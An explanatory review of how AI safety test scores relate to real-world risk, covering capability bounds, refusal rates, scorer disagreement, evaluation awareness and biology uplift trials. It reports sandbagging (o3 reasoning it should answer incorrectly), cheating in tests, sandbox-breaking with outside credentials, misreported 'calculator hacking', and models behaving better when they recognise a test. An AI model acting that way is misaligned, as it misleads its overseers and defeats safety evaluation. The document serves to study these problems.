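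Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the hardest cause to rule out. It usually requires the model to recognise that it is being tested. In an evaluation by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that doing too well on physics questions would count against it, and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Reasoning without such a passage is weaker evidence of honest effort, because models in AISI's tests often cheated without mentioning it there. Extra training on the task may reveal what a sandbagging model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of success, which humans can't supply for abilities beyond their own.

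### How far a score is a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that capability tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better harness, more training or different prompting, and testers have no established method for telling when they have found the best a model can do. Low scores are therefore weak grounds for ruling out danger.

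Success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability unless the model cheated or the test items leaked. A model that crashes a server to pass an exploitation test has shown that it can crash servers, which isn't the ability being tested. The same problem arises when the scoring rule is too generous. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real code. Those solutions show that a model can satisfy automated tests, but not that it can write code maintainers would accept.

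The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart accept the prediction that it will answer about 60% of further questions from that set correctly. Real attackers don't draw their problems from the set, so the model's success rate on those problems could be higher or lower.

Elicitation also limits the bound. Suppose one team spends months building a harness that enables a model to break into a network. This shows what the model can do when well equipped, even if another team fails with a simpler harness, but it doesn't show that a novice with a chat window could get the same result. Some developers now tune their models for their own harnesses, as Kirgis and colleagues note, so a high score in one harness may not carry over to others.

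Attackers may also do better than the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state with ample money and specialists. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the chance to train it further on the task. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. A model acting on its own might also use abilities that no human tester had found.

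### When a token limit undermines the claim

Whether a test condition is a flaw can depend on the claim the test is used to support. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about token limits. They use internal validity to mean that a score reflects the capability it is supposed to measure, and external validity to mean that the capability carries over to real use.

AISI's February 2026 estimate of cyber ability limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If someone uses the estimate to describe models' general hacking ability, the limit threatens internal validity, because a model that was about to succeed when its tokens ran out gets the same score as one that had made no progress. If the claim is only about what models can do with 2.5 million tokens, the score measures that correctly, but the limit threatens external validity because real attackers may use more. At roughly the per-token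 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, so few serious attackers would stop there.

### The assumptions behind a capability claim

A developer who claims that a model can do something should list the assumptions that link the score to the claim and give the evidence for each. A claim that the model can't do something needs particularly good evidence about effort, equipment and budget.

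| Linking assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover the ability named in the claim | A breakdown of the ability, matched to the tasks; agreement with other tests of it |
| The score reflects that ability and not memory, answer format or general skill | Similar results on new items and in another format; weaker agreement with tests of other abilities |
| The model passed by the intended route | A review of the logs of successful runs, alongside the instructions the model received |
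| The scoring is correct | Human checks on a sample of passes and failures |
| The model was trying and had what it needed | Counts of refusals, tool errors and runs that hit a limit; results after further training |
| The result holds beyond this harness and budget, or the claim names them | Reruns by another team, with other tools and larger budgets |

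## From misbehaviour in tests to behaviour in use

A model that can do something harmful may almost never do it. Propensity tests measure how often it does. In some, testers send the model harmful requests and count its refusals or grade its answers for harmful content. In others, they give an AI agent a task in a staged scenario where it could cheat, deceive or break a rule. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of such tests.

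Inferring behaviour in use from that score requires assuming that the test situations resemble real ones, that the scorer counts the right things as failures, and that the model would have behaved the same way outside a test.

### A rate belongs to the situations tested

A propensity rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model misbehaves, so it depends on which scenarios the testers chose. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running an agent's commands. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop may well mean that the newer model is less inclined to do this, but the 3.1% rate is for weakened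 sandboxes. If one real job in 1,000 ran in such a sandbox, and the model behaved there as it did in the test, it would reach outside the sandbox in about 3 jobs per 100,000.

Testers choose difficult situations because failures in ordinary ones may be too rare to study, so their tests will usually produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use. But the rate in use can also be higher, because people bring problems that no tester foresaw. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known types of failure, using preset triggers, and 143 rely on single exchanges, so they would miss failures that build up over a conversation.

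The software around the model may also differ between tests and use. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports testing the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests and the highest rates of helping with benign security tasks and with dual-use ones, which can serve either attack or defence. The refusal and help rates have to be read together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but help with no legitimate tasks. Both describe the model alone, and the product with its safeguards should give harmful help less often.

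### Weighting failures by real traffic

Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to bring a refusal rate closer to real use:

harmful answers per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares of real queries come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT.

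| Category | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real queries | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(The main table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content, which makes violence look like the more common problem. The appendix has them the right way round, and only that version fits the formula.)

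The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about four percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold, mostly because people asked for sexual content far more often. The ranking does not account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than a thousand explicit stories.

The formula also assumes that real requests in a category are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, most of which a language model wrote. It counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, although AIR 2024 has a separate grade for ambiguous answers. WildChat's users, who agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access, may have made different requests from other people. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and present the results as showing that traffic matters, not as precise estimates.

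Potential harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues also tested newer models on scenarios about the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "Good" standard in 12.5% of responses. Yet the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The estimate relies on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice, and it is not a count of people harmed.

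A low failure rate can still matter to someone who uses a model often. At a 1% failure rate, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of meeting at least one failure. If 1,000 people each make 50 such attempts, the expected number of failures is 500, and about 395 people would meet at least one. But if the failures all came from one unusual kind of request, all 500 could fall on ten people who make only that kind. Readers therefore need to be told whether a reported rate is per response, per conversation or per user, and whether the failures cluster.

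### From a failure rate to a cost

A frequency of harmful answers is still not a quantity of harm. Yu and colleagues show what the remaining steps could look like with a rough calculation about copyright. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day, and estimate its yearly legal liability if it ran GPT-4 Turbo:

- The platform handles about 3.65 million queries a year.
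- About 1% of them are jailbreak attempts, going by WildChat.
- The model fails on 0.6% of copyright-related jailbreaks in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.
- About 0.2% of failures lead to legal action. This is the ratio of new US copyright lawsuits (3,944 a year) to takedown notices (about two million).
- A typical award of damages is $31,591.

Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to the nearest power or half-power of ten and get $10,000. The benchmark's failure rate is only one of the five factors, and a platform with a million daily users would face a thousand times the liability at the same failure rate.

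Without a usable figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, the calculation assumes that all of them do. This probably makes the estimate too high, although the estimate also leaves out people who ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak. The ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices comes from copyright disputes in general and may not hold for chatbots.

The damages figure is a less obvious problem because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. An expected loss depends on the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards can make much higher. If the awards followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average would be about 13 times as large, and the estimate would rise to roughly $180,000.

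Some safety researchers object to any such calculation because they think AI failures arise from complicated interactions between people and systems, rather than from parts that fail at a steady rate. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use rough probabilities to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. The copyright example supports a modest version of that reply, because readers can see which inputs would have to change even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten or more, as it may be.

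### What counts as a failure

All these calculations start from a failure rate, which depends on who or what judges the answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of the judge from that of the questions. They took five popular benchmarks, whose harm categories were all drawn from AI companies' usage policies, and split each into its prompts and its scorer (the judging model together with its instructions and scale). They collected answers from 13 open models and graded every answer with all five scorers.

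The scorer from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, rated about 97% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe. The other four scorers rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while the strictest of the others requires specific harmful details. Using these rates in the traffic formula would give estimates that differ up to eightfold for identical behaviour.

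Across the study, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive, not conclusive, because their sample was small. The choice of benchmark hardly affected which models ranked safest and least safe, but the order in the middle changed, and one model tuned for finance shifted by nine places.

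Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, and very differently on privacy, political campaigning and hate. Many of the disputed answers were borderline, such as explanations of how surveillance cameras can expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise only instructions that someone could act on. Such cases have no single correct label, so a report has to state its scoring rule and, ideally, show how the result changes under another reasonable rule.

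### Answers about behaviour

Some tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, rather than observing what it does. One widely cited benchmark casts the model as a babysitter and has it choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence about agents. An evaluator who relies on them must assume that the model's answers match what it does inside a harness with tools, and that its behaviour in the situations described carries over to the others it will meet.

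They illustrate the first assumption with an invented case. In a questionnaire, a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must answer whether it will. An agent in a real company would have no such summary. It would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and an email mentioning an upgrade, and would have to work out that the email was about its replacement. It could also act in many ways, over many steps, instead of answering yes or no.

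Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and treat the match between answers and actions as an open empirical question. Until someone shows that answers match actions, a good questionnaire score supports little more than a claim about how the model answers questions. Staged scenarios with working tools avoid much of this problem, though their realism raises another.

### When the model recognises the test

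Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or may be. It threatens external validity because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that awareness compromises evaluators' conclusions unless they counter it. But removing awareness wouldn't be enough to ensure external validity. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model can believe that a test is real use and still act differently in deployment, because the test represented a different task.

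Most tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Exam-style questions and standard file names often gave the tests away.

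A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of transcripts from one set of staged scenarios, 1.2% of those from another, and 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) warns that monitoring a model's output will systematically miss awareness that the model acts on but never states.

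Anthropic therefore also uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with these tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

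The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of these choices' effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic does acknowledge, as cheema grants, that awareness lowers its confidence in the results. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. But readers can't work out from these acknowledgements how far to adjust a score.

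Suppose an audit found misconduct in 2% of transcripts, and the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43%. If awareness caused all the misconduct, the rate without it would be zero. If all the misconduct occurred in the other 57%, and awareness prevented misconduct in every one of the 43%, the rate without it would be 45%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to narrow the range.

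One outside experiment did measure an effect of this kind. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a staged task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as the 5.1 versions were, so the result also bears on Mythos 5.2.

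peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, the chart covers a single staged task, and a model told outright about a benchmark may react differently from one that merely suspects a test. Still, it gives a reason for caution about falling misconduct rates. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs on most of peralice's other staged tasks, yet it did cheat on an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws. A drop like the one from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test could come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

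### Which way awareness pushes a score

The usual worry is that models behave better when they know someone is watching. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments at Apollo Research in which removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. Scores from an aware model would then understate its misbehaviour in use.

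Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem unlikely. A model that treats a request as an exercise may comply when it would otherwise refuse, and its score would then overstate how often it gives harmful help to real users.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents on long tasks handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six models handled these worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

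Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct aim of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article from the consultancy SEIKOURI, reports a swing of 74 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

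A model's belief about what a test is for may help to reconcile the conflicting results. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examined the written reasoning of a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought that the user was testing its boundaries. The line that peralice added both announced a test and described the benchmark as measuring the agent's behaviour. A count of how often a model suspects a test leaves out its belief about the test's purpose, which seems to matter more.

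A fixed correction for test awareness would therefore not work. If a model handles a warning correctly after learning that the test is about warnings, the result is closer to evidence of capability than of propensity. To estimate the effect on a particular test, evaluators can run it with different stated aims and compare the results with behaviour in similar situations in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use.

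### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can test a new one on real conversations before releasing it. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an AI grader counted the replies that showed each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compared the rates. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

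This method addresses both the choice of situations and much of the awareness problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. The replays also gave better forecasts than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12. The challenging prompts did so in 7, little better than chance, so a test built from such prompts may not even show whether a model will behave better or worse than the last one.

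For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better on average than a simpler forecast that assumed each rate would stay where it was for the previous model, though they did better where rates changed a lot. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the real product, and they think engineers can fix those differences.

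Agreement between the forecast and the later rate doesn't show that either is correct, because both come from the same grader. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. The conversations also leave out business customers and chats with attached files, and people may ask a more capable model to do things that nobody asked of its predecessor.

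Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. In a separate study of coding work by OpenAI staff, another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original files and records of past tool use, an AI judge could hardly tell its responses from real ones. Outside researchers don't have such records or OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of the private conversations, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

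Replaying ordinary traffic is least useful for the rarest failures, since a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Developers still need staged tests for these failures, and separate evidence of how often the dangerous situation arises.

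## From what a model can do to how much it helps a person

In many of the harms that safety reports consider, a person does the damage with the model's help. Estimating the risk of these harms requires knowing the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with their next best option. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

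Definitions of uplift differ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while AISI's definition concerns how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. An uplift figure could therefore refer to students doing laboratory exercises or to people planning an attack.

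### A comparison with the next best means

Uplift is a causal quantity. For one person attempting one task, it is the difference between how well they would do with the model and how well they would do without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers usually assign people to two groups at random and compare the averages:

average uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

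A model's score when it works alone gives neither of these averages. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. If people with a search engine already get 85%, the model can't add much. If they get only 10%, it could add a lot, but people may ask it the wrong questions or reject its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model. The model-alone result helps show whether assisted people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

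Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, dividing performance with the model by performance without it. Ratios make different tasks easier to compare but don't show the starting success rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both have a ratio of 5, though the second adds a hundred times as many successes. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. In a small study, an infinite ratio may be only weak evidence of this, because when none of ten unaided people succeeds, the 95% upper bound on their true success rate is still 26%.

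The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. If the group has the internet but no AI, the study measures everything that AI adds to the internet. A developer about to release a new model may instead want to know how much it adds to the models people can already use, which will usually be less. But several releases that each add a little could together produce a large gain over the internet alone.

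### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet only.

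Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that can't replicate by itself. They had 39 four-hour sessions, an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task. They had no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. They could try each task as often as they liked.

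The assisted group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using such models before the random assignment. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered their main outcome, success at all three "core" tasks, before the trial began.

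Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site also published the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
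| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive over several generations. The assisted group succeeded about six days sooner, with fewer attempts. It also had a higher success rate, but if the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a lead at least that large about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). That is suggestive, but the researchers compared four tasks, and with four independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 22% of the time.

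Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because people dropped out after random assignment, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that the assisted group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even if few finished.

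After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The interval's upper end matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates, but an analysis chosen after the trial is weaker evidence than one registered in advance.

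### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A study may fail to find a significant difference because the true effect is small or because the study is too small to detect it. The second explanation is a serious possibility here because Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but only about 6% of participants succeeded overall.

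With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them would have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had.

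The main result is also fragile. Two more successes in the assisted group would have turned its 21% shortfall into an 18% lead.

The confidence interval is more informative than the lack of significance. It runs from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, so the trial is evidence against a very large benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to matter, and the Active Site interval excludes 5 but not 2. It is therefore fair to conclude that mid-2025 models did not make novices like these five times as likely to finish, but not that the models gave no uplift.

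The forecasters who lowered their estimate of outbreak risk after learning of this trial had reason to lower it somewhat, because many experts had expected a much larger gain. But the result would not justify treating the uplift as zero.

### Large gains on screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied many of the same models and found a much larger benefit on written and programming tasks. They gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with models and with the internet only. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, under one of these conditions.

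Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the ratio of the two success rates, so the 4.16 can't be compared directly with Active Site's 1.42.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored 27.7% and unassisted novices scored 5.1%. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

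Models working alone often did better than the people they were helping. On a molecular biology benchmark, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%, so the novices' answers reflected only part of the models' ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, assisted novices did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Solo scores were therefore not enough to predict assisted scores. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, concludes that "model capability alone does not determine risk".

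Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where assisted novices scored 53.4% and unassisted ones 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they removed most of the advantage of using a model by giving every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based. They also left out a required section of the instructions by mistake, so the result is hard to interpret.

The study has other weaknesses. The groups were small, participants knew whether they had AI help, and some had experience testing language models, which might have made them better than most novices at getting useful answers. These weaknesses make the exact size of the gain uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

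### Why both results can be right

An on-screen task needs only a correct written answer, which a novice can sometimes copy from the model. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the procedure, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. The Active Site participants had to do this over many steps. Suppose a model raises the success rate at one step from 40% to 80%, but only one person in ten completes all the others. The share of people who finish the whole task then rises from 4% to 8%, a gain that a trial of Active Site's size would usually fail to detect.

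The chat logs from the Active Site trial suggest that help varied by task. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group and were right about as often. Forty percent of them never uploaded a picture to a model. Yet heavier use of the models didn't predict success in cell culture, so more use alone may not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching.

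SecureBio and RAND researchers re-examined the trial's logs and laboratory notebooks and found a different cause for results that some people had taken as evidence that tacit knowledge remains a strong barrier. In the original analysis, 56 of the assisted participants appeared to have chosen the right components for the cloning task, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many of the 56 had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

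Wrong advice therefore explains some failures that had looked like a lack of hand skills. The 41% may overstate how easy the practical part was, because people who got the planning right may also have been more careful at the bench. The figure also covers only the assisted group, so it does not measure uplift.

Forecasts depend on why the novices failed. If poor advice held them back, better models could remove that obstacle even if novices' manual skills didn't improve. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on lab inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for people without lab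 experience, but most people in both groups failed at the two other core tasks.

### Novices or experts

Novices may be the wrong people to study, because a model might first be useful to trained people, who can ask sharper questions, recognise a bad answer and do the practical work. If so, a trial that tests only novices would give a late warning. Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence scientist.

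The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. This calculation assumes that both groups are equally likely to want to cause mass death, and it ignores the experts' much better chances of succeeding. Studies of both groups are still needed because a model could help them in different ways.

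There is little evidence on who gains more from using a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, says only that uplift "may" depend on how much users already know, and suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In a 2024 trial with GPT-4, OpenAI asked 50 experts and 50 students to work through planning a biological threat. With access to the model, experts' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale and students' was 0.25 points higher, but OpenAI did not find these differences statistically significant.

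In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) simulated users with increasing knowledge by giving AI agents prompts with increasing biological detail. More detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models did worse. This is a reason to doubt that expertise always improves results. But a more detailed prompt is a poor substitute for an expert, who can also spot the model's mistakes and ask again.

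Expert trials are harder to run. A co-author of the Active Site study, writing for METR, points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and dual-use work needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do, so random groups of ten might be badly matched. Researchers can address this by having each expert do similar tasks with and without the model, in random order, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. This requires tasks that are equally hard, and what people learn on the first must not carry over to the second.

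### Trials with newer models

Laboratory trials quickly become outdated as new models are released. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the 2025 logs and handle badly written prompts better. This makes greater uplift plausible, but only a new trial with human participants could measure it.

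Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a written trial in which PhD-level biologists designed protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to the model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference and a ratio of about 1.7. Even the best plans weren't fully viable. The result is good evidence that a model can improve experts' written plans, but it doesn't show whether they could carry them out. In an earlier Anthropic trial, the ratio was 1.97 for experts using Claude Opus 4.5, but the task was different, so the two ratios don't show a trend.

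Most of the other recent evidence comes from models working alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Its failed experiments and ambiguous images are closer than quiz questions to what a struggling novice would bring to a model, but no novice takes part. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model remained highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump. This doesn't show that uplift has stayed level since 2025, because those earlier models were already much newer than the ones in the Active Site trial.

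The METR article proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the benchmarks used between trials are still a good guide. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to fit a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This would require many more trials than now exist. Laboratory and on-screen work would also need separate formulas, because the two 2026 results are so far apart.

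### Choices in designing an uplift study

In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the measured benefit of using a model depended on whether success was counted after one attempt or two. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure that takes about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it succeeded, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The researchers report three successes without it, but they describe only one additional success in that group, which would make two. The ratio therefore fell to either 1.3 or 2.

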